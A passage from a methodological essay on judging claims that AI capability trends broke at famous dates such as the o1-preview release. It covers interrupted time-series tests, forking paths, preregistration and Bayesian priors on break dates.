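y = a + b·t + X·[d + c·(t − T)]

X is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The original article multiplied the slope change c by t instead of by the time since the event, t − T. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected this in a *Corrigendum*. With the original formula, a series whose slope increases by 7 points a year at year three, without any jump, would have a level shift d of −21.

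From this practice come five tests for a causal story about an AI trend:

- The analyst took the date from evidence outside the series.
- The analyst stated the lag between cause and effect.
- The analyst said whether to expect a level shift or a slope change.
- The analyst named a control series.
- Some possible result would have counted against the story.

The date, lag and shape determine the critical value. If all three come from outside the series, the critical value is 3.84. Allowing any lag up to six months in a four-year record means searching an eighth of the record, which requires a critical value above 5.65, the value for searching a tenth. Even at a known date, testing for a jump and a slope change together requires 5.99. The control series helps show whether the event caused the break, but doesn't affect the critical value.

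Lopez Bernal and colleagues discourage using the outcome data to choose the shape of the effect, because chance fluctuations can then be mistaken for a real effect. One of the six shapes they illustrate is a temporary slope change that leaves a lasting level shift. A one-off catch-up in reinforcement learning compute would produce that shape, but in a hinge model the slope change is permanent.

They also warn about changes in data collection near the time of the event. METR made such a change in January 2026, when it introduced a new task set.

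A claim that a trend broke on a set date can fail when tested, as one did in *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025*. The researchers put the break at March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the country. They estimated a jump of 14,416 examinations (95% interval −7,438 to 36,269) and a slope change of −375 a month (−1,673 to 923), neither of which was statistically significant. The intervals are too wide to show that the pandemic had no effect, but the researchers kept their date instead of searching for one that gave a significant result.

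### Developers that adopted reasoning at different times

A control series protects against crediting an event with the effects of something else that happened at about the same time. WeirdML might serve as a control for reasoning models, but Epoch AI saw that it was unaffected before explaining why it should be.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe another safeguard, which is to compare places where the same intervention started at different times. Each place's series should change at its own start date. AI developers released their first reasoning models up to five months apart, so their scores allow a rough version of this test. The figures below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores. The jump is the gain from a developer's previous best model to its first reasoning model, and the later rate covers the period up to the developer's last record of 2025.

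| Developer | First reasoning model | Points a year before | Jump | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Google | January 2025 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 20.5 |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 10.9 |

Three of the four developers gained about seven points with their first reasoning model, although Anthropic's gain took four months. Only OpenAI improved much faster afterwards than before, and its slow earlier rate is largely due to GPT-4's long lead. This favours a level shift at each developer's own date over a general slope change in September 2024.

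Each rate depends on just two scores, so the evidence is limited. Google and DeepSeek were also catching up with OpenAI in 2024, which raised their earlier rates and could hide a later acceleration.

### Which date an event supplies

A law takes effect on a known day. A new AI method has several possible dates, and they can be more than a year apart:

| Kind of date | For reasoning models | When |
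|---|---|---|
| Invention | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method later used for R1 | February 2024 |
| Training | OpenAI trains o1-preview | Before September 2024 |
| Internal use | OpenAI's staff start using it | Before September 2024 |
| Release | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 |
| Wide adoption | Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic have all released reasoning models | February 2025 |

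With these dates, an analyst can credit reasoning models with almost any break in 2024. The analyst can attribute a break in March to the invention, one in June to the training, one in September to the release, and one in early 2025 to the spread of the method. If a break can fall up to two months either side of a date, these explanations cover about 17 months of a four-year record, so a break placed at random would fit at least one of them 35% of the time. If only the release date counted, it would fit 8% of the time.

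The forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* shows how this happens without bad faith. The original poster found a bend in early 2024 and looked for a cause. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came too early, since OpenAI had used it in a 2022 model, and o1-preview came several months too late. One commenter proposed GRPO and thought the break could move to about the middle of 2024 if outside knowledge supported that. Another suggested cleaner training data, citing a paper from mid-2023. With this many candidates, the participants could have proposed a cause for a break at most dates from 2022 to 2024.

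The right date for a break is when its cause first affects what the series measures. The ECI plots public models by release date, so a new training method can affect it only when a developer releases a model trained that way. For the speed of research inside a company, internal use matters more, which is a good reason for METR to date Anthropic's models by when most employees could use them. For AlexNet's effect on other laboratories' spending, the right date is the contest result plus the time needed to buy hardware and train a model.

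When a change cannot be dated to a single day, Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend defining the period of introduction and treating it separately, or modelling a gradual roll-out as a slope change. The spread of graphics processors among researchers would need one of these approaches.

### Forking paths and preregistration

An analyst who picks a landmark after seeing the chart has a multiple-testing problem even if they ran only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and calculating it requires considering what the analyst would have done with other data. Tests the analyst would have run on a different chart therefore count too.

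One of Gelman and Loken's examples involves a choice of dates. Two psychology papers from 2013 tested whether women behave differently when they are most fertile. One team defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found significant effects, and the first team called its choice standard practice. Gelman and Loken argue that each window seemed obvious to the researchers given the data they had, and do not accuse anyone of trying several.

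Researchers can insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data had shown. Gelman and Loken ask why they then did not preregister it, by publishing the plan before seeing the data. Researchers can instead concede that their analysis depended on the data, but argue that a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but say that the p-value then loses its meaning and the researcher should weigh the result against prior knowledge instead.

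Nobody can credibly preregister a test for a 2024 break in the ECI, because everyone who works on the subject has seen the chart. Preregistration is still possible for future scores and for old records that nobody has collected. An analyst could register a prediction about university laboratories' hardware budgets from 2008 to 2016 and then request the accounts.

### How often a random break lands near a famous release

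Suppose an analyst has a 48-month record and a list of ten releases famous enough to take the credit for a break. The analyst accepts a match within two months either side, so each release covers 4 of the 48 months. A break at a random date misses one release with probability 44/48. If the releases are also scattered at random, the chance of matching at least one is

1 − (44/48)¹⁰ = 58%

If the ten windows do not overlap, they cover 40 of the 48 months, or 83%. A wider margin makes a match almost certain:

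| Margin either side | One release named in advance | Any of ten, scattered at random | Any of ten, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 35% | 42% |
| 2 months | 8% | 58% | 83% |
| 5 months | 21% | 90% | 100% |

Five months is the gap between Epoch AI's best break date and the release of o1-preview.

Real releases give a similar result. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were all released between the start of 2022 and the end of 2025. Windows of two months either side of each release cover 65% of those four years. In 2024 and 2025, they miss only about a week in November 2024.

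A break that coincides with one of many releases is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it. Even if a true cause always produced a match, a match with any of ten scattered releases would be at most 1.7 times as likely if the causal story were true as by chance. If one release is named in advance, a match with it could be up to 12 times as likely.

### The case for landmark dates

A strict rule against landmark dates would also make breaks harder to detect when reliable outside evidence could have dated them. Most AI series have fewer than 20 record-setting models, which gives a search over all dates little power. If a break is large enough that a test at its true date would detect it 80% of the time, searching the middle 80% of the series instead, with a critical value of 9.11, lowers the chance of detection to a little over 40%. Getting back to 80% would take nearly twice as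 many models over the same period.

Knowledge from outside the trend data is also evidence. Engineers know that reasoning training improves scores because they can compare the same base model with and without it. Ignoring such evidence when dating a break would be a mistake, as Perron and his colleagues argued about historical events in economics.

Era labels can also be useful without any statistical claim behind them. Readers who see "since AlexNet" know roughly which years the writer means and which methods were common. In *From the Stan users list* (2016), a post on his blog, Andrew Gelman writes, "The time series, whatever it is, has a change point at every time." On this view, conditions are always changing somewhat, and the number of breaks is a modelling choice. A label is a problem only when an analyst fits separate growth rates on either side of its date and reports the difference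 as a finding.

### A prior over break dates

Bayesian methods offer a compromise between fixing a date in advance and searching for one using the data alone. The analyst uses outside knowledge to give each possible date a prior probability, then updates it according to how well a break at that date fits the data. *A Bayesian Change Point Model for Historical Time Series Analysis* (Western and Kleykamp, 2004) uses this approach to study wage growth in 18 rich countries. The model's other estimates, including the growth rates before and after the break, then reflect the uncertainty about its date.

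Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015), in *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, applied the idea to weather records. A US weather station moves or changes its instruments about six times a century, and each change can shift the recorded temperature. Station logs are incomplete, and not every change they list has an effect. Climatologists usually consult the logs only to check breaks they have already found. Li and colleagues instead gave each month in the log a 2.1% prior probability of a break and every other month 0.42%. This fivefold preference made real breaks easier to detect and date.

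The method works because a station log is short. In AI, most months contain some notable release, so nearly every month would get extra weight and the weighting would barely distinguish between them. With the ECI scores that Epoch AI searched, giving September 2024 five times the prior weight of April would make it about 1.5 times as probable as April. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, which would justify the same extra weight for that month and make it much more probable than either.

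A bell curve centred on a single event avoids this problem. Its width should reflect uncertainty about the lag and about which of the event's dates matters. The table applies three priors to the 17 record-setting models in Epoch AI's search, assuming exactly one slope change and no jump:

| Prior for the break date | Median date after seeing the scores | Chance of a break on or after 12 September 2024 |
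|---|---|---|
| Even from March 2023 to May 2025 | Mid-April 2024 | 11% |
| Centred on o1-preview's release, standard deviation 3 months | About 10 July 2024 | 21% |
| Centred on o1-preview's release, standard deviation 1 month | Early September 2024 | 38% |

Both bell-curve priors start with a 50% chance that the break came on or after the release, and the scores lower that chance. The narrowest prior mostly returns the date the analyst put in, because 17 scores are too few to outweigh it. An analyst should therefore publish the prior alongside the result and show how the result changes with a wider prior.

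The same calculation can compare two explanations for the break. If public reasoning models caused it, it should come after the release, but earlier reinforcement learning could have caused a break before then. The scores favour the six months before the release over the six months after by about 5 to 1. This is moderate evidence, and it depends on assuming there was no jump.

A uniform prior is not necessarily neutral. Koop and Potter (2006) warn in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-point Models* that uniform priors and other common choices can have undesirable properties when a series may contain several breaks.

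### The cases against the five tests

| Case | Outside date | Lag stated | Shape stated | Control series | Could have failed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian smoking ban, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Fixed date justified, because a law supplied it |
| Oil shock, 1973 | Disputed | No | Yes | No | No | Treat as searched, because economists already knew that growth had slowed |
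| AlexNet, 2012 | Mostly | No | No | No | Partly | Use a range of years, because 2010 fits about as well |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Treat as searched, because the date came from the chart |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Treat as searched, because analysts matched the release to a bend they had seen |
| AI-assisted research at Anthropic, October 2025 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treat as searched, because the early forecasts did not give this date |
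| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Too early to judge, because only one model followed the latest split |

AlexNet is a better source for a break date than the other AI events because it is famous for its accuracy rather than its training compute. OpenAI also drew the boundary at around 2012 before it had estimates for older systems, which could have refuted the claim of a change by showing equally fast growth.

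The AlphaGo claim was specific enough to fail, and it did when GPT-4 used far more compute than the separate trend predicted.

For reasoning models, the release date is public and the effect of the training can be measured without a trend line. But analysts did not specify how soon the trend would change after a release or what form the change would take. It would have been much easier to test a claim that each developer's first reasoning model produced an immediate level shift.

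For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio could be tested against the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, but the result depended on which model was chosen as the dividing point.

### A break claim that could fail

Suppose a researcher expects faster progress once models can keep learning after release by updating their own weights as they work. The best ECI score has recently risen by 14 points a year, so if that rate doubled, the score would be 14 points above the old trend after one year.

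The researcher needs to know whether a gap of that size would stand out. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval extends 6.4 points above the trend on 1 January 2027, seven months after the last model used in the fit. At the rate it is widening, it would extend about 9 points above the trend after 18 months. A doubling would be visible by then, but a 50% speed-up, worth only 7 points, would not. The researcher could therefore publish the following claim before any such model sets an ECI record:

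> The event is the release of the first model that sets an ECI record and, according to its developer, updates its own weights during use. The break will come six months later, because the developer needs that time to build what the model has learned into a successor. From then on, the best ECI score will grow twice as fast as before, with no jump. The old trend is the line through the reasoning models that set records before the event, and nobody may refit it afterwards. The control series is the best score among developers that have not released such a model, and it should stay on its own earlier trend. The claim fails if, 18 months after the event, the best score is less than 9 points above the old trend. It also fails if the best score was already above the old trend's 90% prediction interval at the break date, or if the control series has risen above its own trend by more than half as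 much as the best score has risen above the old trend.
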